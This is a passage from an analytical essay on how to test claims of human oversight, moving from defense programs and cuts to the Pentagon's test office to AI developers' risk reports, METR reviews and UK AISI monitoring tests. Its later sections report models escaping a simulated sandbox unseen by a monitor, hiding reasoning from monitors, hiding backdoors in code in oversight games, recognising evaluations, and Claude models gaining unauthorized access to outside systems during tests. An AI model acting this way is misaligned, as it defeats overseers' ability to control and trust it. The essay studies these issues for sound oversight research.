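MacKenzie's *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) examines mathematical proofs about computers. Defense and intelligence agencies funded much of the early American work on these proofs. His most telling case is VIPER, a microprocessor that a British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed in the 1980s for uses in which errors could kill. Its promoters advertised a proof that the design was correct. Avra Cohn, a Cambridge computer scientist who carried out part of the proof, cautioned that a proof applies to a description of a chip, not to the chip itself or to what its designers intended. Reviewers working for NASA later questioned whether the proof was complete.

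Charter Technologies, which had bought rights to VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 over the claim of proof, but went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. MacKenzie and two colleagues had predicted four years earlier that a dispute over the meaning of proof would end up in court. Smaller disputes of this kind continue. In the 2026 contest for neural-network verification tools, the organizers had to decide whether a failure caused by rounding overturns a proof.

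Proof still has value, but these limits support the HACMS practice of pairing proofs with an independent attack, since the attackers did not have to assume that the provers' description of the machine was correct.

### Suchman's objection

In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman examines Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyze drone video with machine learning. She argues that military discussions of accuracy confuse whether a weapon hits its intended target with whether the person targeted is a legitimate target. Technology can make weapons more precise without reducing uncertainty about who is a legitimate target, and better testing would not solve this problem.

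Her argument shows that most of the tests assume testers know the correct answers. When ANSR's drone reports who is friendly, hostile or neutral, testers can score it because they assigned those roles themselves. They would also know which errors they had planted to reveal an inattentive supervisor. In a real city there is no list of correct labels, and the military's records may contain the mistakes that the system is supposed to avoid. A machine trained on those records could match them 99 percent of the time and still be wrong about many people.

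Testers can reply that a weapon that fails when the labels are known should not be used where they are unknown. Kitware reached that conclusion about its own drone from its benchmark. This is a good reason to keep such tests, but only for ruling weapons out. A high score cannot establish that a weapon identifies legitimate targets in war, because the testers assumed that the targets in the test were legitimate.

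### The case for the programs

Defenders of DARPA's programs can make a strong general argument that a research program exists to find out what is possible, and that demanding a field-ready measure of human control at the start would have prevented most of this work. DARPA also published many of its targets in advance, which is why outsiders can criticize them. Its researchers sometimes reported results that hurt their case, including the Oregon State finding that no explanation design worked best throughout and the small correlations from the In the Moment program.

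Defenders can add that the Pentagon still has to test a weapon itself, with oversight from an office that neither built the system nor wants to buy it. They can argue that a weak proxy therefore does limited harm, because a later test should catch what it missed.

The first part of this defense is convincing, but more so for early programs than for late ones. By 2022 DARPA had six years of experience with trust and explanation and could have required a way for medics to refuse both systems. The second part depends on the later test, and the office that oversees that test has changed a great deal since 2025.

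### The operational test office

The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, mostly oversees tests that the military services run. Greg Zacharias, its chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said that the office checks whether testers designed and ran a test correctly and drew conclusions that the data support. It then reports to the defense secretary and Congress. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, called the office "the hammer" because its annual report brings press and congressional attention to problems that a service might prefer to fix quietly or not at all.

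In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, a Department of Defense memorandum dated May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He also ended its contractor support within a week, though the office could ask for some of it back after 60 days. He gave two main reasons: an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery, and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The department added in a statement that the services and combatant commands deserved "greater trust".

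At least one outsider saw some merit in this reasoning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense", although he valued its work. Zacharias predicted that the office would fail at its mission and described the appeal to contractors as "No testers, no failures." Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, cited unnamed sources who said the office's plans to oversee tests of the Golden Dome missile shield had helped trigger the cuts.

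GAO reported in June 2026 that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told GAO that they each now handled more programs, or programs in unfamiliar fields, and that weapons with undocumented shortcomings were more likely to reach troops. Stopping work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

According to GAO, the office fell from 89 civilian posts to 30 in June 2025, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. Other counts start from 94 or 126, so the size of the cut depends on the source. The office also dropped about a third of the programs it watched, going from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. By these figures, the number of programs per civilian post still rose from about 3.0 to 3.8, not counting the loss of contractors.

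The office's influence depends on the rank of its staff as well as their number. The reorganization eliminated the senior civilian deputies, who had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs, according to GAO findings quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). A junior analyst may find the same fault in a weapon as a senior executive but have more trouble getting a general to listen. Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, also wrote that as of May 2026 the department had given no analysis to justify the cuts.

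New weapons can also bypass the office. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects on the "middle tier" pathway, a faster route through acquisition. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these projects. GAO reported that some of the office's staff feared the services might use this pathway to avoid certain tests, but it had not shown that they did.

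The two-thirds cut in the budget request for fiscal year 2027 falls unevenly, as the Department of War's figures show:

| Budget line | 2026 | 2027 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational test and evaluation | $151.5 million | $101.4 million | −33% |
| Live fire tests, which show how weapons and vehicles stand up to real munitions | $108.1 million | $11.0 million | −90% |
| Operational test activities and analyses | $76.5 million | Nothing | −100% |

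The budget exhibit gives no reasons for the amounts, and some of the work could move to other accounts. The memorandum's argument about redundancy may be the intended justification. The same request would raise DARPA's funding from about $4.8 billion, including money from a separate 2025 law, to $5.0 billion. DARPA's budget would then be about 45 times the test office's, up from 14 times in 2026. Congress makes the final decision. A law it passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties, and the Senate's draft defense bill would add to those duties.

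In summer 2026 the department also removed the office's annual reports from public view. An official said adversaries could use AI to compile profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The worry is plausible, since software can now combine scattered details from decades of reports with very little effort. But the reports were unclassified, and the law requires the office to produce a version fit for release. On August 17 the watchdog group POGO found that the files were still online and only the links had been removed, and it posted its own copies. The reports provide much less of the leverage LaPlante described if the press cannot see them.

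### Which measures reached service

Auto GCAS's threshold of 1.5 seconds of available time is the clearest example of a research measure that carried over into operational service. The measure was physical, the test subjects were pilots like the eventual users, and those users could switch off the system if it annoyed them.

The Defense Science Board, by contrast, advised the Pentagon to abandon autonomy levels. The closest thing to a measure of human control in acquisition guidance comes from safety engineering and is older than most of DARPA's programs. The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E (2012), classifies software partly by whether a person or an independent system could detect a hazard and intervene in time. Software that allows no such intervention gets the most thorough scrutiny if its failure could be serious. This test is similar to adding up the time needed to notice,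 decide and act in the patrol drone example. But engineers usually assign the category by analyzing the design, so they may count an operator as a safeguard without measuring how quickly an operator can respond.

Operational testers have measured trust mainly with questionnaires. In 2020 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that has long supplied the test office with analysts, published a nine-item survey of trust in automated systems, covering how well users understand a system and how well they think it performs. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) defends surveys as often the only way to assess usability, workload, fatigue and frustration. That is probably true of frustration, but testers can also measure trust by planting errors and counting how many the operator accepts. Relying on the questionnaire alone is risky, because the Army aviators' trust ratings failed to predict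 their use of automation.

The same annual report proposes building diagnostics into software so that testers can find faults early, an idea related to ASIMOV's test ports and Assured Autonomy's monitors. It also calls for merging much of the testing that contractors, engineers and military users now do separately. Early testing is cheaper and leaves time for repairs, but the final evaluator may rely more on data from the company whose product is being evaluated. An independent party would therefore need to check how the company collected that data.

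No public test guidance appears to have adopted a pass mark from XAI, ACE, In the Moment or ASIMOV. The Pentagon's digital and AI office has published guidelines for testing AI, but they lack an active collection of military benchmarks, according to CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*. CSIS found that only about 2 percent of recent benchmark studies concerned defense, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. It recommends "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. The Pentagon would not have to invent this method, because XAI's evaluator planned a similar comparison in 2018, with explanations switched on and off.

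Acquisition policy also makes it hard for such methods to spread. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies, including involving testers earlier and seeking continual input from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. In August 2026, Warren and Norcross wrote that it had not yet carried out any of the 13. The 2027 budget requests nothing for the "activities and analyses" line, which has partly funded this kind of work. According to HigherGov's *Operational Test Activities and Analyses*, the line paid for modernizing test policy, processes and methods across the department.

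## Testable oversight claims in civilian alignment research

Companies that build advanced AI models have a problem much like DARPA's, because they claim that people can oversee their models well enough to keep the risk of a catastrophe low and need evidence that would convince outsiders. Much of that evidence comes from alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue their developers' intended goals and to detect when the systems don't. These researchers have started to measure oversight, but few of their claims have all five parts of a test specification.

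### Risk reports and safety cases

Some developers now publish risk reports, in which they argue that their own models are acceptably safe. An early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's Claude models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe. In the August 2026 edition, Anthropic raised one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

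A report of this kind is close to a safety case, which is AI researchers' name for an assurance case about a model. The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight main claims. One is that severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior without the company knowing is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment existed, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The two claims combine as follows:

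*chance of catastrophe by this route ≤ chance of hidden misalignment × chance that safeguards fail*

If the first chance is 2 percent and the second is 40 percent, the limit is 0.8 percent. If the chances are 5 and 50 percent, which someone might describe in much the same words, the limit is 2.5 percent, about three times as high. Testers can estimate how often safeguards fail by planting failures and counting how many get through, but they have no comparable way to estimate how often a model hides its aims.

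*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument that a safety case can use: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it is trustworthy, or (for much more capable systems) credible AI advisers say it is safe. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but it is also the first to stop holding, because the next model may be capable of causing a catastrophe.

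OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar mix of evidence: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. "We cannot claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it," the company wrote.

### METR's review of October 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the eight-claim argument. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk was low as of July 2026.

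However, their reason differed from the company's. They thought the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and were much less convinced by the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

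Jurkovic and colleagues also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. This may be their most serious criticism, because an answer of "low" is not evidence if the method would produce it whether the risk was low or high. An ASIMOV benchmark that gave every weapon the same score would be useless for the same reason.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

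In most of its other reviews, METR also accepted the conclusion but disputed the argument. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. The exception is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim in the February 2026 edition that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

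### The UK institute's report on monitoring

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report drawing on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterward. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested monitoring directly. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports how well monitoring continued to work in the institute's tests of new models.

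Developers usually monitor an AI agent with a second model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action or alert a person. AISI uses two definitions of monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines it as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The December report defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. The second definition is much easier to measure, because testers can count how often the monitor catches such behavior. But a monitor could catch every forbidden action and still leave its users with little idea of what the agent was doing the rest of the time.

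The results were discouraging, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the report. Testers first measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A monitor can only read the reasoning a model writes down, so a higher number means the monitor misses more of the work.

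In another test, models tried to leave a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting every run, it escaped undetected about 16 percent of the time (0.36 × 0.45).

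The 45 percent figure measures how much protection the sandbox and monitor gave once a model tried to get out, while the 16 percent figure also reflects how often it tried. Neither figure estimates the rate in real use, because the developer's safeguards were off and other sandboxes were stronger. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. Even with these limits, AISI published a miss rate for a monitor, which DARPA's Assured Autonomy program had no target for.

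### Weaker judges and stronger models

Monitoring gets harder when the monitor is less capable than the system it watches, which will normally be the case if AI exceeds human ability. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that still work in that situation. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often a weaker overseer succeeds.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" treats oversight as a game between two language models, in which one tries to catch or beat the other. It uses four games. In one, a model hides a backdoor in computer code and the overseer looks for it. In another, the models debate in front of a judge. The other two are Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies, and a war game. The paper pairs models of different strengths to estimate how skill in each game rises with a model's general ability.

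They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. The weaker player's expected score is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))*

so a player rated 400 points lower should score about 1 ÷ 11, or 9 percent. General ability and skill at a particular game are different things, though, and a model 400 points behind overall may be much closer than that in debate.

The researchers then used their results to study a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which becomes the trusted checker of the next, and so on. Using more steps narrows the capability gap between each checker and the model it checks, but every step has to work. If each step independently succeeds 80 percent of the time, a three-step chain succeeds about 51 percent of the time.

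At an overall gap of 400 points, the calculated success rates were 51.7 percent for debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for finding backdoors and 9.4 percent for the war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

These figures come from curves fitted to games between models, so they don't measure how often an engineer would miss a real backdoor. However, the success rate varies widely between games. A developer who tested only debate would report that oversight works about half the time, but it works one time in ten for code, where companies use AI agents most heavily. The experiment also links the success rate to a gap in ability. A developer could use such a link to state in advance how capable a model may become before the company's oversight claim no longer holds.

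### A test for the supervision of a coding agent

Most developers make a less ambitious claim, such as "engineers can supervise this coding agent." Suppose the agent proposes changes to an online shop's software, and an engineer must accept each change before it goes live. The following example uses invented numbers to show one way to make the claim testable.

| Part of the specification | Supervision of the coding agent |
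|---|---|
| Property claimed | Engineers reject seriously flawed changes before they go live, and accept most sound ones |
| What testers observe | Each engineer's decision, and the time it takes, on 4,800 changes, 120 of them with a planted flaw |
| Pass mark | Engineers reject at least 114 of the 120 flawed changes within 15 minutes each, and at most 10% of a sample that a separate panel judges sound |
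| Test conditions | 24 of the shop's own engineers, each reviewing 200 changes over ten working days with their usual tools, with five planted flaws at times they don't know |
| Judge | An outside evaluator, who plants the flaws, keeps the answer key and publishes the result |

The company also states in advance that if the engineers fail, it will withdraw the claim and have two engineers review each change until the engineers pass a new test with new flaws.

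The pass mark is set to show, with 95 percent confidence, that engineers catch more than 90 percent of such flaws. If their true rate were exactly 90 percent, they would miss six or fewer out of 120 only 3.8 percent of the time. They would miss seven or fewer 7.8 percent of the time, which is above the 5 percent limit, so the test allows at most six misses.

This makes the test strict. Engineers who really catch 95 percent of flaws would pass only about 61 percent of the time, while those who catch 98 percent would nearly always pass. A company worried about failing through bad luck could pay for a larger test. The calculation also assumes misses are independent, which they probably aren't, because a tired or careless engineer may miss all five flaws. It would therefore be better to recruit more engineers and give each fewer flaws.

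The time limit depends on the workload. The agent produces 20 changes a day for each engineer, and 20 reviews of 15 minutes take five hours. If the company raised the agent's output to 60 changes a day for each engineer, engineers would have only five minutes per change in the same five hours, and the old result would no longer apply.

Only one change in 40 has a planted flaw because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7 percent of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If real flaws turn up once in 1,000 changes, even this test will overstate how well the engineers find them.

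The limit on rejecting sound changes is meant to stop engineers from passing by rejecting everything. The problem of engineers accepting everything is easier to overlook. If all the other changes were sound, an engineer who did this would score 97.5 percent on the earlier measure of appropriate reliance without catching a single flawed change.

The evaluator also has to decide what kinds of flaw to plant. A reasonable mix might be 40 security holes, 40 changes to parts of the software that nobody asked the agent to touch, and 40 cases in which the agent misdescribes its work. The evaluator should report the results for each kind separately, because if all six permitted misses were false descriptions, the engineers would have caught only 34 of those 40, or 85 percent, and still passed overall.

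Some of the flaws should also lie outside the engineers' field, such as an error in how the shop calculates sales tax. In *Aligned to whom?*, Lopopolo (2026) writes as a software engineer who is unhappy with the code that models produce by default, and is therefore reluctant to trust them in accounting or law, where he couldn't spot the equivalent mistakes. An engineer reviewing a tax calculation has the same problem. Finally, the evaluator needs a way to block any flawed change that an engineer accepts, so that the test doesn't damage the shop.

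### Checking assumptions and measuring misses

Several practices from the defense programs would improve civilian oversight claims. One is to state the assumptions behind a safety argument and check that they still hold while the system is running, as Assured Autonomy did with its conditional evidence.

Anthropic's own experience shows the need for testable oversight claims. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Any argument that the test was safe because it was sealed off no longer held, and nothing warned the people running it.

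Automatically checking for outside connections would have been simpler than judging what the models intended. AISI, which had its own incident in 2026, now does something similar. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter limits on internet access and real-time monitoring of tests. Monitoring also has to be turned on, and in at least one case it wasn't. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, the lapses covered in Anthropic's August report include one in which unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources and nobody was monitoring them.

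Alignment researchers also measure how often the overseer misses something. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a fourth in a set of transcripts it had left out. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

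The scan found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but four is a small sample. A scan that caught only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so the result can't rule out a detection rate that low at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The same partner also built the tests that produced the known incidents, and other kinds of incidents might look different. Anthropic would have learned much more about what the scan could miss by planting 100 varied fake incidents in the transcripts.

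### Outside judges and published thresholds

Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was assembling transcripts to share with METR. This is a good argument for outside evaluators, since their requests for records can be enough to make a company improve them.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team the kind of access employees have. Six METR staff received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no equity in the company they assess.

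Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot act as a real check because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit.

DARPA's evaluators had more authority than METR does. They reported to the agency that paid the contractors, so a bad result could cost a team its funding. METR can only publish its findings, and sometimes it can't publish much. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. In a separate assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary.

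The charge that METR is too close to the company to disagree with it is weaker, since METR has disagreed in public. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gives outsiders some basis for comparing developers. An outside evaluator's independence matters less when others can repeat the test. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, made a related point about the new arrangement, saying that repeatable tests matter alongside access.

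Published thresholds help for the same reason. Anthropic has said that AI's contribution to its own research might become dangerous once it doubles the pace of progress, and it reported in August that this had not happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Without a stated threshold, Anthropic and METR could have argued only about general impressions. But if two informed parties can read a threshold differently, it still lacks a clear rule for measurement. DARPA's loose definition of coverage for ASIMOV had a similar weakness.

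### General-purpose models and test recognition

Other features of the defense programs depend on the kind of machine they tested. Engineers testing a taxiing aircraft can specify the runway, speed and weather conditions, so they can state the limits of their evidence. A general-purpose model might be used to fix a website and then to plan a laboratory experiment. Testers cannot list all its operating conditions in advance, so they cannot sample them fairly.

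A safety case based on inability needs an upper limit on what the model can do. METR (2026) could not establish one for Claude Mythos 5 after testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and would have needed harder tasks to do so.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by making narrower claims. The test for the online shop covers one agent, one body of software and one workload. It would provide little evidence about the same agent working on a hospital's records, and a new version of the model would need a new test, as the retrained taxiing network did. A company with thousands of uses for a model could not test them all this way. It would have to choose those where a missed flaw would do the most harm, and admit that it had not measured the rest.

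A more basic difference is that a model may recognize a test and behave better because of it. In one set of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Such suspicion doesn't prove that a model changed its behavior, but it makes good results much harder to interpret. Anthropic lists this problem among the limitations of its own risk report.

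The coding test avoids part of this problem because it tests the engineers, using flaws the evaluator writes. Even if the agent behaved perfectly for all ten days, the test could still measure whether the engineers notice mistakes. It can't measure whether they would notice flaws that a capable model had designed to escape them, since the people who write the planted flaws may not think of the same tricks. A pass would therefore support the claim that the engineers can supervise a model that makes unintentional errors, but it would be much weaker evidence that they can supervise one that is trying to deceive them.

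### Whether the defense record is a good model

A skeptic could argue that civilian researchers should look for measures outside defense programs. Few of DARPA's measures of trust, explanation or ethics were ever checked against what happened in service, and the Pentagon's own testers have adopted hardly any of them. Copying them might only make AI companies look rigorous. A company could meet a published pass mark for years without learning whether it was related to safety.

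This is right about many of the individual measures, and there is little reason to borrow ASIMOV's coverage metric or ACE's trust ratings. But the coding test borrows a way of writing claims down, which makes a bad measure easier to spot. Because DARPA had described In the Moment's forced choice, outsiders could work out that it left no room for refusal. A claim that engineers "remain in control" is too vague for them to check in this way.

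AI companies are also better placed than DARPA to check their measures against results in actual use. DARPA's programs ended before most of their technology reached users, while a coding agent's changes go live every day and leave a record. The shop could track which accepted changes later proved faulty and see whether engineers who caught more planted flaws also let fewer real ones through. Twenty-four engineers would be too few to give a clear answer, but a large software company could compare thousands.

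That kind of evidence also has a weakness, because it includes only the failures that someone eventually finds. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in a test in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody found it until August. In March, METR had drawn some reassurance from that model's clean record in public use. The incident doesn't contradict METR's statement, which was about public use, but it means that several months without a reported incident are weak evidence unless someone has measured how well the company searches for incidents.

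### The oversight duty in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to ensure that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, border control or critical infrastructure. It would not normally cover an online shop's coding agent. Legislators have postponed the Act's duties until December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

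The article is more specific than the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, and most of the items could be included in a test. The right-hand column compares the list with the test for the coding agent.

| What overseers must be able to do | Does the coding-agent test measure it? |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Partly: it counts the flaws that engineers catch |
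| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much | Partly: testers could compare misses in the first and last days |
| Interpret the output correctly | No: engineers would also have to explain what each change does |
| Decide not to use the output, or override or reverse it | Partly: it covers rejecting a change, but not undoing one that is already live |
| Stop the system | No: this needs a separate trial with a running agent |

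The second item is unusual for a law because it treats the overseer's automation bias as a problem for designers. But a designer could try to satisfy it with a warning message, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure whether the warning works. Another article requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which covers some of what the Patriot crews lacked.

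Article 14 requires oversight to be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. This is sensible for a law that covers so many products, but like the word "appropriate", it doesn't define how much oversight is enough. Technical standards may eventually do so. Developers also assess their own compliance for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, so the law often doesn't require the kind of outside evaluator that made the HACMS result convincing.

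The most concrete rule concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces from a camera. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. An inspector can easily check for two signatures, but the protection depends on whether the two people make the same mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, only 4 percent get past both. If both trust the machine when it shows a high score, they will confirm the same false matches, and the figure stays at 20 percent.
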